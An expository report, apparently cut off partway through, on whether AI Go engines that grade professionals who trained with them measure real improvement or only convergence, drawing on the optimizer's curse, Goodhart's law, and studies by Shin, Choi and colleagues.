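# Circularity when an AI model grades people who learned from it

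## How AI programs came to grade human decisions

Professional players of Go, an East Asian board game, now train with computer programs that play far better than any human. Researchers wanted to know whether this training had improved the players' decisions, but no human expert could grade the moves with authority, so they used a program for that too. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) used the program Leela Zero to grade 749,190 moves from professional games played from 2015 to 2019. Professionals had themselves studied with Leela Zero since its release in 2017. After strong programs became public, the grades rose by about three quarters of a percentage point of winning chance per move.

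The players may have learned to find better moves, but they may also have learned to find the moves that Leela Zero ranks first, which would raise their marks even in positions where Leela Zero is wrong. The same doubt applies to any study in which an AI system grades people who learned from it or from a closely related system.

### The game and the engines

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on one of the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move, but a player can capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them. At the end, each player counts the points their stones occupy or enclose, and the higher total wins. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives extra points, called komi, typically 7.5. A professional game lasts about 216 moves, counting both players' moves, in the records of Korean professionals that Shin, Kim and Kim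 (2020) collected for *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*.

Go players follow opening patterns that earlier players worked out. In 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024, Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found only 256 different combinations of the first two moves, and eight of these covered 90 percent of the games. After those two moves, the possibilities become too numerous for any person or computer to check one by one.

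An engine is a program that plays a board game and rates moves. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on such programs, describes the classic design as two functions. One looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and the other scores how good each resulting position is. IBM's Deep Blue worked this way when it beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Modern Go engines use a neural network to rate positions. For any position, the network predicts the expected result of the game and a probability for each possible next move, as *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes for the program AlphaZero.

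The network trains on games that the engine plays against itself. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes this procedure for KataGo, which started from random moves and used no human games. Each game produces a record of who won and which moves the search favoured. Training adjusts the network to predict both more accurately, the adjusted network plays new games, and the cycle repeats. A new version of the network replaced the current one only if it won at least 100 of 200 test games against it. KataGo's main run lasted 19 days and produced 4.2 million games.

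When the engine analyses a position, it grows a tree of continuations, pass by pass. Each pass starts from the position on the board and at every step follows the move with the highest value of

V + 1.1 × P × √T / (1 + N)

Here V is the average value of the positions already examined after that move, P is the probability the network gave the move before any search, N is the number of earlier passes through the move, and T is the number of passes through all the moves available at that point. The first term steers the search toward moves that have turned out well so far, and the second toward moves that look promising and have had few passes. The engine's preferred move is the one that ends up with the most passes.

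The *win rate* is the engine's estimate of the chance of winning from a position. It is not a frequency observed in human games, so people who reach a position with a win rate of 60 percent do not necessarily win six times in ten. The estimate is based on games between copies of the engine and depends on the scoring rules set for it. Shin and colleagues excluded moves after the 150th from one comparison because Leela Zero's estimates were based on the Chinese komi, while the matches followed other rules. They keep the term "win probability" because Go players use it, but caution that its exact interpretation is more subtle.

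A *move-quality score* follows by subtraction. Suppose the engine puts Black's chance at 54 percent after its own preferred move and at 51 percent after the move that the human player chose. The human move then trails by 3 percentage points:

gap = win rate after the engine's move − win rate after the player's move

A player who picks the engine's move has a gap of zero. Some studies reverse the sign or subtract the gap from 100 so that higher means better, but the score still measures the same thing. A cruder measure, the *match rate*, counts only how often the human and the engine choose the same move. Both measures use the engine's choice as the standard, and the move-quality score also uses the engine's values for both moves.

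### From AlphaGo to the study room

Until 2016, Go programs had been stuck for years at the level of a strong amateur, and experts thought they were at least a decade away from beating the best professionals. Then DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in a match in Seoul that ended on March 15, 2016. Lee said afterwards, "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more."

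The European champion Fan Hui had lost five private games to AlphaGo some months before. According to Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*, he came to see the game completely differently and rose sharply in the world ranking. His rise could have had many causes, but the ranking is based on results against other people, which no engine graded.

In 2017 a later version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke as saying that after thousands of years of human effort "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong". A few months later AlphaGo Zero, which had learned from self-play alone, beat that version 89 games to 11.

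At first, professionals had little to study from. DeepMind published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, then retired the program. Players could see its moves and argued over the reasons for them. Useful tools came from other developers. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, added a neural network to his free program Leela in February 2017. That October he released Leela Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaGo Zero. The Leela Zero project ended in 2021, but KataGo, released in 2019, is still in development. Researchers disagree about when the new era began. Choi and colleagues use February 2017, when they judge that the public first got an engine stronger than the best human, while Shin and colleagues use the release of Leela Zero in October.

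With an open engine and a viewing program such as Lizzie, a player can review a finished game move by move. The program marks several candidate moves with coloured circles, each showing a win rate. It also shows how play would probably continue and how much the win rate falls if the player chooses a move other than the engine's. A player who doubts the engine can try a different move and see the engine's reply.

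This changed what players meant by a mistake. They used to replay games with colleagues and debate where things had gone wrong. In an interview that Choi and colleagues quote, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, said such discussions had become almost meaningless. He considers a move an error if it lowers an AI program's estimate of the win rate from 60 percent to 40, and a critical mistake if the drop is from 80 to 20. The researchers also measured errors with an AI program's win rates, counting drops of ten points or more.

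### Why researchers wanted a machine to grade

Judging decisions by who wins is a limited alternative, because a game has only one result for some two hundred moves. A player can make a good move and lose through a later blunder, or play badly and beat someone who plays worse. Wu met the same problem in training KataGo, where the final result is "noisy and binary" and does not show which part of the board led to the loss. Results between humans can also miss improvement across a whole profession. Every game has one winner and one loser, so if all the players improve equally, their win–loss records stay the same.

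Human judges can assess single moves, but people accept their verdicts partly because of reputation, not only because of evidence. Beheim describes a reply in one opening sequence that had become popular in the late 1980s and early 1990s and had a respectable record. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, singled it out as poor, and it disappeared from professional play shortly afterwards. He may well have been right, but the players who dropped the move were relying mainly on his judgment.

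Chess researchers had already used engines for this reason. *Chess, Chance and Conspiracy* (Segal, 2007) examined a claim by the former world champion Bobby Fischer that Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov had prearranged the games of their 1985 title match. Fischer's only concrete evidence was a run of 18 consecutive moves by White to light squares. Segal wanted to know whether the moves in the run were unusually good or bad. He wrote that it would be presumptuous for "mere mortals" to second-guess world champions, so he used the program Fritz, which had drawn matches with the world's leading players in 2002 and 2003.

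Segal was comparing moves inside the run with moves outside it, so he only needed Fritz to recognise strong moves consistently and to make errors that did not favour either group. He did not claim that Fritz was infallible or even better than the champions. It was easy to accept that Fritz's errors favoured neither group, because the two champions had not learned chess from Fritz. A similar assumption is much harder to make when comparing Go games from before and after players began studying with engines, because any quirk the grading engine shares with the players' engines would favour the later games.

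Later chess studies were far larger. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, graded more than 11.6 million decisions from elite players' games between 1985 and 2021. They used the engine Stockfish, which is rated about 700 points above the best human, and called its choices an objective benchmark. They found mostly steady improvement over the period and no marked effect on the best players from the recent neural-network engines. So grading with an engine does not necessarily produce a jump in scores whenever a new generation of engines arrives. But the study left out the first ten moves of each game, which players are most likely to have prepared in advance.

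Shin and colleagues argue for using a superhuman program to grade human decisions in Go. A program no stronger than the players cannot judge them with authority, and it would miss improvements beyond its own level. A much stronger program can also compare decisions from quite different positions by measuring how far each falls short of the best move it can find. The argument has force, since an engine that beats every human must choose better moves on the whole. But it doesn't establish whether the engine is right about a particular position, or whether its mistakes are random or concentrated where players have learned to copy it.

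### Teacher, evaluator and ground truth

In this report, the *teacher* is the AI system that people learned from or took advice from, and the *evaluator* is the AI system that scores their decisions. The evaluator may be the teacher itself, a related system or an unrelated one. *Ground truth* is a standard of correctness that does not depend on either system's judgment.

Professionals studied with Leela Zero and other engines, and Choi and colleagues used a May 2020 version of Leela Zero to grade them. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo to grade 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. Although KataGo is a different program from Leela Zero, it is not independent of the engines players learned from, because players have studied with KataGo too and its design closely resembles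 that of AlphaGo Zero, which Leela Zero copied.

Go has a ground truth because the rules determine who would win from any position if both sides played perfectly. A move that turns a won position into a lost one is a mistake, whatever an engine calculates. Players can sometimes work out perfect play late in a game, but nobody can do so for an opening, which is where the marks rose most. If the teacher and the evaluator both overrate an opening move, a player who adopts it can get a higher mark even though the move is worse than the one it replaced.

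Learning also differs from help during a task. Professional tournaments forbid engines at the board, so players must rely on what they have learned from them. A player who breaks that rule can score higher without having learned anything. In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional secretly consulted an engine during an online match, and later confessed. Shin and colleagues calculated in the 2020 paper that her average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.02 percentage points, against 2.35 in her other matches. Many workplace studies also measure performance with help, though the help is permitted. Bilalić and colleagues cite an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which ChatGPT cut the time professionals needed for their tasks by 40 percent and raised the quality of their output by 18 percent. Those figures don't show what the professionals could do without the tool.

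Even where people have learned from an AI, they may have learned to resemble it more than to beat those who learned from it earlier. *Convergence* is the movement of people's choices toward those of the AI, whether or not the choices get better. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a replay of three centuries of human Go games. A program similar to AlphaGo Zero chose the same move as the human players more and more often over that period, with a steep increase since such a program became public in 2017. This may be because people copy the AI's solutions and pass them on to each other. If the solutions are good, copying them also improves people's play.

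Language models, the systems behind chatbots, now grade human work too, from school essays to computer code, and they have their own biases. Unlike a game of Go, this work has no final score to settle disagreements about its quality. Many of the people being graded have also used language models to learn or to write. As in Go, a higher mark could mean that people's decisions have improved, that they have become more like the evaluator's, or both.

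## When agreement with the evaluator counts as improvement

A small model separates decisions that are better from decisions that only score better. Suppose every option open to a player has a true value. The evaluator has no access to that value and produces an estimate, which is off by some error:

estimate = true value + error

The error is positive for options that the evaluator overrates and negative for those it underrates. Now let a group of players choose in the same positions twice, once before and once after studying with an AI teacher, and let the evaluator grade both sets of choices. Subtracting the earlier grades from the later ones gives

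measured gain = true gain + (error on the new choices − error on the old choices)

If an evaluator overrates every move by ten points, the measured gain is still correct, because the errors on the old and new choices cancel. The measured gain is wrong only when the average error on the new choices differs from the average error on the old ones. Studying with a teacher can cause this difference if the teacher and evaluator have a *shared error*, a mistake they both make in valuing options.

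### A gain of two points and a loss of one

Suppose a position has two sensible moves. Move A has a true winning chance of 50%, and move B has 49%. The players used to choose A, but they switched to B after studying with an engine that rates B higher.

| | Move A | Move B | Gain from switching to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 50 | 49 | −1 |
| Engine that taught the players | 50 | 52 | +2 |
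| Unrelated evaluator | 50.5 | 49.2 | −1.3 |

If the same engine grades the players, they appear to have gained 2 points when they have actually lost 1. The difference of 3 is the amount by which the engine overrates B. The unrelated evaluator overrates A by 0.5 and B by 0.2, so it measures a loss of 1.3 points instead of 1. It still gets the direction right because its errors have nothing to do with the players' reason for switching.

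On the move-quality score, the players' gap was 2 points while they played A and fell to zero when they switched to B. Because B was the engine's first choice, the gap would have fallen to zero whatever B was really worth. When the engine that taught the players also grades them, adopting its first choice can never lower their marks, unless a different version or a longer search has changed that choice. So for copied moves, higher marks are no evidence that the engine is right, and they show improvement only if one already trusts the engine's judgment of B.

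### Why a teacher's favourites tend to be overrated

In the example, the engine's error was on the move it ranks highest, and errors do tend to occur there. In *The optimizer's curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates have no bias overall. This is because picking the highest estimate favours options whose estimates are too high as well as options that are good.

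In Smith and Winkler's illustration, three options are all truly worth zero, and their estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever chooses that option can expect to be disappointed by that amount. With thirty options, the overestimate grows to about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. It shrinks when the true values lie further apart, which still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the simulation figures in their paper. In Go, the optimizer's curse should therefore matter little in a fight where only one move saves a group of stones, and more in an opening where several moves are nearly equal in worth.

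How much of the overestimate ends up in a study's results depends on how closely the evaluator's errors follow the teacher's. Suppose players used to choose at random among the three worthless options and now take the teacher's favourite. Suppose also that the evaluator's errors are as large as the teacher's and correlate with them at r. The evaluator will then overrate the favourite by 0.85 × r on average. If the teacher is also the evaluator, r is 1, and the study reports a gain of 0.85 where there was none. At a correlation of 0.5 the false gain is about 0.43, and at zero it disappears.

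An engine's search removes some of this, because looking more closely at the most promising moves corrects many accidental overestimates. It does less to correct a mistake that the network makes in every position of a certain kind, because the network makes the same mistake in positions further down the tree. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation of how good such options usually are, which lowers the highest estimates. Doing this properly requires knowing how large the errors are.

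### The case for a superhuman evaluator

All this would matter little if the errors were small enough. Suppose no estimate is off by more than e in either direction. At worst, the evaluator overrates the new choice by e and underrates the old one by e, so

measured gain − 2e ≤ true gain ≤ measured gain + 2e

If an engine's scores are never off by more than 1 point, a measured gain of more than 2 points cannot be a true loss. The engine in the example was off by 3 points on one move, so only a measured gain of more than 6 points would have ruled out a true loss.

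The bound is tighter for an average over many moves. If players change their choice in only one position out of five, the other four contribute neither gain nor error, and the average is off by at most 2e/5. Choi and colleagues measured a rise of about three quarters of a point per move. If one move in five changed and the players faced the same positions before and after, errors of up to 1.8 points on every changed move could not account for the whole rise. In practice, errors also run in both directions and partly cancel. We can therefore trust a far superior evaluator when it measures large gains, as long as its superiority does keep e small.

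This supports Shin, Kim and Kim's argument that only a program stronger than the experts can grade them. In the 2020 paper, Shin and colleagues call their move-quality score, the Human-AI Gap, an objective standard because it is the same for every player and year. It also contains more information than the match rate, which counts a slightly inaccurate move and a disastrous one equally as failures to match. In the 2023 paper, Shin and colleagues add that an AI can find optimal decisions "free of human biases", especially if it learned by playing against itself.

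One check on the measure used game results, which no engine decides. Over nearly a million moves, players who won their games had an average gap of 3.43 points, against 3.88 for those who lost. The difference is in the right direction, but much of it would follow from how engines score a game. An engine gives both players about a 50 percent chance of winning at the start and gives the winner nearly 100 percent at the end. Apart from the engine's revisions to its own estimates, that swing can only come from the loser's moves falling short by more than the winner's. Any evaluator that rates a won game correctly by the time it is won would therefore give winners the smaller gaps, even if it evaluated openings poorly.

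Engines do play better than professionals, but only on average. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), a chess study with the same kind of measure, says that the engine's move is not necessarily the best conceivable, but is on average better than any human player could find. Suppose that an engine's choices are 3 points better than a professional's, averaged over 100 moves. They could be 4 points better on 80 of the moves and 1 point worse on the other 20. Students copy the moves they can remember and reuse, rather than a random sample. In Go, that favours openings, which recur, over fights in the middle of the game. If students copy mainly those 20 moves, they will play worse but get higher marks from the engine.

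Superhuman strength makes this less likely, since a program that wins so consistently is probably good at openings too, but doesn't rule it out. Such a program is still fallible. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) reports that KataGo succeeded in 90.8 percent of matches against a program that solves positions exactly. Self-play also removes only the biases a program would have picked up from humans. A program that learns from its own games rarely sees the positions it avoids, so it has few chances to correct its mistakes about them.

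### Goodhart's law

Economists know a version of this problem from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to guide policy by measures of the money supply, and each tended to pick the measure that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had targeted. The economist Charles Goodhart describes this in an account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked offhand that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article on British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was following Keith Hoskin, as McIntyre (2000) notes.

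Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways the collapse can happen. Two of them require neither cheating nor perverse incentives. In the *regressional* variant, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its error, an effect also called the optimizer's curse. In the *extremal* variant, selection leads to cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal as it did in the cases people had observed. This may happen when players follow an engine into openings that nobody used to play.

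Professional Go players are an unusual case for Goodhart's law because they want to win games, and nobody pays them to score well with Leela Zero. But a player who drops a move while studying because the engine shows a lower win rate is selecting on the same number that researchers later used as a grade. That selection is enough for the regressional variant of the law to apply, even though the players weren't thinking about the researchers.

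How bad the result is depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the same model as above, in which the measure equals the goal plus a discrepancy, and examines how well the two correlate among the highest-scoring options. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, the correlation fades, but extremely slowly. If rare discrepancies are enormous, so that their distribution has a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation can turn negative, and choosing higher-scoring options then does harm.

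For thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. With an overall correlation of 0.9, it is unwise to select more narrowly than the top 49 percent of options. Selecting the top 14 percent requires a correlation of 0.99, and the top 1 percent requires 0.99995. A Go engine picks one move from as many as 361. Most legal moves are plainly bad, so an engine's values could correlate almost perfectly with the truth across all of them and still be unreliable among the few that a professional would consider. For most of their results, El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the law without that assumption, which suits Go better because an engine may well misjudge some kinds of position more than others.

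### What a good move is good for

So far, the true values of 50 and 49 have been chances of winning between unspecified players. People judge moves by at least three standards, and a move can be better by one and worse by another.

Under *perfect play*, every position is either won or lost, since a komi of 7.5 points rules out ties. By this standard, a player who is 20 points ahead and gives up 5 of them to keep the game simple has made no mistake. Two moves can differ slightly in quality only if one counts the final margin in points.

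In the Go forum thread *On the accuracy of winrates*, dfan notes that an engine's win rate measures the chance of winning between engines, or in AlphaGo Zero's case, against itself. KataGo's developer, who posts as lightvector, warns that the figure's meaning depends heavily on the network, and mentions one called ELF that jumps to 95 percent after a small opening error. So a gain of 2 percentage points on one engine's scale may be 1 or 5 on another's, even if the two engines agree about every move.

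Professionals care about their chance of winning games between humans, where both players have to find the follow-up moves themselves. The best measurements of how far this chance differs from an engine's evaluation come from chess. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) studied 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish rates as level to within a tenth of a pawn. People reached these positions about 16 million times in one month on the website Lichess. For each position, Park compared White's results with what the players' ratings predicted. Some positions favoured White and others Black, typically by about 2 percentage points.

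To rule out chance, Park randomly divided the accounts into two groups that shared no players. The imbalances in one group predicted those in the other with a slope of 0.69. A slope of 1 would mean that the imbalances carried over in full, and 0 would mean that there was no relation. Random noise could explain the entire gap between 0.69 and 1. The pattern recurred in games played eight months later. In 71 positions, both groups showed an imbalance of at least 5 points in the same direction. Players on the disfavoured side also thought longer over their moves.

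Park does not claim that the positions themselves cause the imbalance, because these players chose their own openings and the people who enter a line may be unusually good at it. Park also had lc0, an engine from a different family, rate the same positions, and it agreed with Stockfish on 1,660 of the 1,661. This finding matters more for the choice of evaluator. An independent engine can expose a shared error, but two engines that agree about play between engines may both be poor guides to play between people.

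Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, offers a likely reason for the difference. Positions with similar ratings can have very different sequences of best moves, some nearly forced and others full of choices. Most players struggle with the second kind, especially when neither side is more than a pawn ahead, as in about two thirds of positions. Experts are the exception, so professionals may lose less than Lichess players when they follow an engine's advice. Ordinary players also win less often than engines from the same advantage. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) compared players and engines with similar ratings and, to be cautious, subtracted 0.08 from its engine-based scores to estimate human ones, where a win counts as 1.

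A gain of less than one point on an engine's scale is smaller than the typical imbalance that Park found in positions the engine rates as equal. In principle, a professional could adopt an opening that engines handle slightly better, struggle with the play that follows, and win fewer games despite a higher grade. An engine may also grade a move lower even though it is a good decision against a human, because the move sets a problem that is difficult for the human but that the engine would solve at once.

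### When the positions change as well

In the model, players face the same positions before and after they study. Historical game records don't meet that condition, because the players' own moves create the positions they face next. Scores can therefore change even if nobody chooses better or worse moves in any kind of position.

Suppose professionals fall short of the engine by 1 point in calm positions and by 5 in complicated ones. If half of their positions are of each kind, the average gap is 3 points. If a new style of opening makes three quarters of the positions calm, the average falls to 2, even though the players are exactly as good as before at both kinds of position. Steering for calm positions may be sensible, but the smaller gap doesn't show that it is. The gap can also grow while everyone improves, because opponents who have also studied with engines may set harder problems.

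Differences of this size are realistic. In the games that Shin and colleagues collected, the gap is small in the opening, grows as fighting begins, and shrinks near the end, when few sensible moves remain. Comparing only moves with the same number removes part of the problem, but the twentieth move is still a different task in a quiet game than in one with heavy fighting.

The scale also introduces a distortion. A player whose best move leaves a 3 percent chance of winning can lose at most 3 percentage points, however bad the move. If games become lopsided earlier than they used to, the losing side makes more of its moves in positions where mistakes barely lower its chance of winning, so its average gap falls. A researcher can avoid all of these problems by giving the same positions to people who have studied with the AI and people who have not, which is easy in an experiment but impossible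 with old game records.

### How independent the evaluator is

Studies differ most in how closely the evaluator is related to the teacher. Researchers can measure how much this matters in language models, because developers often train one model on another's answers and then use a third to judge the result. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a small model on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 prompts and another copy on Gemini 1.5's. Both teachers then judged the two students against each other. The researchers calculated how far the win rate each judge gave its own student exceeded the average of the win rates both judges gave that student.

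When the teacher was also the judge, the excess was 23.6 percent. It was still 19 to 22 percent when the student had learned from a model that had learned from the judge. It fell to 8.9 percent when the judge was a different model from the teacher's series, such as GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4o, and to 2.8 percent when the judge came from an older series by the same company. The result for indirect learning suggests that a similar excess could appear in Go, where players can pick up an engine's preferences from colleagues without using the engine themselves.

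The percentages don't carry over to people or to board games. Much of the bias came from the style and format of the written answers, and Go moves have no prose style. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove the style, the excess for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. The bias was also weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and nearly absent between GPT-4o and a Llama model. But the ordering follows from the error model, and it gives a ranking of designs for studies of people.

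The weakest design uses the same model as teacher and evaluator, as when Leela Zero grades professionals who studied with Leela Zero. Any mistake they copy from the teacher then counts as a gain. An evaluator from the same family is somewhat better, whether it is a later version of the teacher or a separately trained program with a similar design, like KataGo. It still shares some of the teacher's errors, and nobody knows in advance how many.

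An unrelated model is better still, but programs built by different teams may not be independent. They may have learned from similar data, and positions that are hard for one program tend to be hard for others. Researchers can test for this by comparing the errors of the evaluator and the model people learned from on positions with a known solution. In Go, a strong and truly unrelated evaluator is hard to find.

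The most independent designs use no model to decide who was right. They can judge by the winner of a game, the solution to a fully solved position, the outcome of an event that was forecast, or a biopsy. A biopsy qualifies only if the AI under study had no part in the diagnosis. If it did, medical researchers call the resulting distortion incorporation bias.

A more independent standard can be preferable even if it is much noisier, because averaging over many moves reduces independent errors but not shared ones. If an unrelated evaluator is typically 5 points out on a single move, and its errors are independent of each other and of what the players copied, the error in an average over 10,000 moves is about 0.05 points. A shared error of 1 point on the copied moves is still 1 point after ten million of them. This is why Segal could rely on Fritz. But Shin and colleagues are right that there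 is a limit. A weak evaluator marks down strong moves that it can't assess correctly, so its errors depend on how well people play, and it becomes least reliable once they have overtaken it.

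## Three studies of professional Go graded by an engine

Three research projects have used engines to grade professional Go on a large scale, and all three found higher marks after strong engines became available. In each, the grading engine was either a program that players studied with or one closely related to it. The projects differ mainly in how they tried to show that the players had learned from AI.

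### The gap before and after Leela Zero

In a 2020 paper, Shin and colleagues graded 1,357,523 moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. Leela Zero supplied both the preferred moves and the win rates. On average, the win rate of the move played was 3.49 percentage points below that of the preferred move. A minority of bad moves pulled up this average, since half of the moves fell short by less than 1.68 points and a quarter by less than 0.39.

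The researchers compared three periods, divided by AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the release of Leela Zero in October 2017. Players could study an AI's moves after the win, and after the release they could also see an engine's evaluations and the continuations it expected. The gap hardly changed after AlphaGo's win but fell markedly after Leela Zero's release, mostly in each player's first 50 moves. Shin and colleagues conclude that experts learn from an AI when they can observe its "reasoning processes", but learn little from seeing its actions alone.

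The timing could also mean that players were picking up Leela Zero's particular preferences. AlphaGo's published games could teach players what AlphaGo preferred, but Leela Zero gave them the same kind of numbers that the study later used as grades. Leela Zero's grades would rise most at the second date whether players were learning its preferences or explanations were helping them understand the game.

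### Players in military service

Shin and colleagues used South Korea's military service to test whether the engines had caused the change. Men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. While serving, professionals can play in a tournament at most once a month, and they have neither the time nor a powerful enough computer to study with an engine. The researchers compared players who were not serving with players who were serving when the AI programs came out and had no access to them for at least six months.

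After open engines appeared, the gap fell by 0.278 points more for players with access than for players in military service (standard error 0.094). In the months between AlphaGo's victory and Leela Zero's release, the difference was only 0.076 (standard error 0.133). The researchers also checked whether military service itself affected play by running the same test on players who had served in 2015, before AlphaGo's victory. They found no significant effect.

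This is good evidence that access to engines changed how professionals played, but weaker evidence for the distinction between seeing an AI's moves and seeing its reasoning. The 95 percent confidence interval for the later period is a reduction of 0.09 to 0.46 points, while the interval for the earlier period runs from a reduction of 0.34 to an increase of 0.18. The intervals overlap so much that AlphaGo's games may have had an effect of similar size that the study was too imprecise to detect.

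The comparison also doesn't show whether the changed moves were better, because Leela Zero graded both groups of players and only one group had studied with it. Suppose a school gives one class lecture notes that contain some mistakes, then uses the same notes to mark the exams of that class and another. The class with the notes will do better. Even if we were sure that the notes made the difference, we wouldn't know how many of the extra marks were for repeating the mistakes.

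In *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a later version of the research, Shin, Kim and Kim made the military comparison their main result. They define an "optimal decision" in a footnote as the best decision that the player or the AI can make, which may differ from the true best decision, and add that they are interested in "how humans make decisions like AI that is far superior to humans". By that definition, they set out to measure convergence. They also claim that decision quality improved, but this depends on the AI being superior in the particular positions where players came to agree with it.

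### What the cheating case validates

The 2020 paper also examined the case of the young professional who confessed to consulting an engine during an online match. In that match, her average gap over her first 50 moves was less than half the average in her other 51 matches. Her median gap was only slightly smaller than usual, at 0.60 points compared with 0.75. Most of the difference in the averages came from large mistakes that she made in other matches and avoided in this one.

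Shin and colleagues regard this as a validation of their measure, because she confessed to having help from an AI and the gap shrank as expected. The case does show that the measure can detect engine-like play, although it rests on 50 moves from one match. But the gap would also have shrunk if the AI had given her bad advice, as long as Leela Zero misjudged the same moves. The advice was probably good, because engines are far stronger than professionals, but the evidence for that comes from matches between engines and people, not from the size of her gap.

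### Seventy-one years of openings

The 2023 paper by Shin and colleagues covered a much longer period and switched the evaluator to KataGo. The researchers took professional games from 1950 to 2021 from a commercial database, Games of Go on Disk, and graded 5,857,513 moves from the first 60 of each game. KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations for each move, 58 billion in all. The resulting score, the Decision Quality Index (DQI), is 100 minus the gap, so a move that matches KataGo's choice scores 100.

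The researchers estimated how the DQI changed from year to year, with a separate baseline for each player. To their surprise, it improved comparatively little between 1950 and 2016. It then rose sharply. The Go forum thread *AI makes humans better* gives the yearly figures as between −0.2 and 0.2 up to 2015 and about 0.7 from 2018 to 2021. These must be differences from a baseline, since the index runs up to 100.

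The flat line makes it unlikely that the rise after 2016 just continued an old trend, but it doesn't show that the standard of professional Go stayed the same for 66 years. Because each player has a separate baseline, the model would produce a flat line even if each generation played better than the last, as long as individual players stayed at about the same level throughout their careers. After 2016, however, individual players began to get higher marks from KataGo than they had earlier in their careers.

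### The novelty index

The 2023 paper's distinctive claim is that AI improved decisions by encouraging players to try new things. For each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that produced a sequence no earlier game in the database contained. They subtracted that move's number from 60 to get a Novelty Index, so a game whose first new sequence appears at move 10 scores 50. The index tends to fall over time because, as more sequences are recorded, players have to go further into a game to reach a new one, but it rose sharply after superhuman AI arrived.

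The researchers then tested whether new moves had become better. Their regression estimates three effects on the DQI: 0.598 for moves played after the arrival of AI, −0.608 for the first new move of a game, and a further 0.515 for first new moves played after the arrival of AI. Adding these up gives the average for each kind of move, compared with an ordinary move before AI:

| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
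|---|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.608 | +0.505 | +1.113 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.598 | +0.598 |

First new moves gained almost twice as much as the others, though they started from a lower level. After the arrival of AI, they were no longer a serious disadvantage, but they still scored 0.093 points below the rest.

Each game also has only one first new move, out of about 60 graded moves, so its extra gain of 0.515 raises the average by less than 0.01 points. Almost all of the rise in the DQI came from the other moves. Leaving the known paths early may lead to better decisions later in the game, but this regression doesn't measure that. Shin and colleagues say only that novelty "may have improved" decisions, and they leave to future research whether AI increased novelty, which in turn increased quality.

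The grading here is circular too. Before 2016, new moves came from human experiments, and KataGo rated them below established play. Afterwards, many players could test a new idea on an engine before using it in a tournament, and drop it if the win rate fell. KataGo would then rate the surviving ideas highly whether or not they were good. The researchers did test whether players had simply memorised the AI's moves, and concluded that this could not be the whole explanation.

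Beheim examined a later edition of the same database without engine grading and found less upheaval than the Novelty Index suggests. The mix of first and second moves changed abruptly in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to what it had been before AlphaGo. Moves 3 to 5 followed a similar pattern. When Beheim mapped games by the similarity of their first 50 moves, no new clusters of openings appeared in the AI era. Both results can be right, because a single unusual move can make a sequence new even if the game belongs to a familiar family of openings. AI seems to have brought mostly new variations within openings that players already used.

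Other writers have often repeated the conclusion with fewer reservations. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Lanctot, one of AlphaGo's developers, is delighted that human play has improved "due to the creative moves taken by superhuman AI". Bilalić and colleagues describe all three projects as showing that players' decisions got better, and cite the comparison with players in the military as evidence that AI drove the improvement. That comparison supports attributing the change to AI, but the claim that decisions got better still relies on the engines' grades.

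### The match rate as proof of learning

Choi and colleagues studied a shorter period in more detail. They used the May 23, 2020 version of Leela Zero to grade the first 30 moves of 24,973 games played from 2015 to 2019 by 1,241 professionals from several countries. The computation took about three months. The teacher and the evaluator were very close in this study because the Korea Baduk Association and the South Korean national team had trained with Leela Zero.

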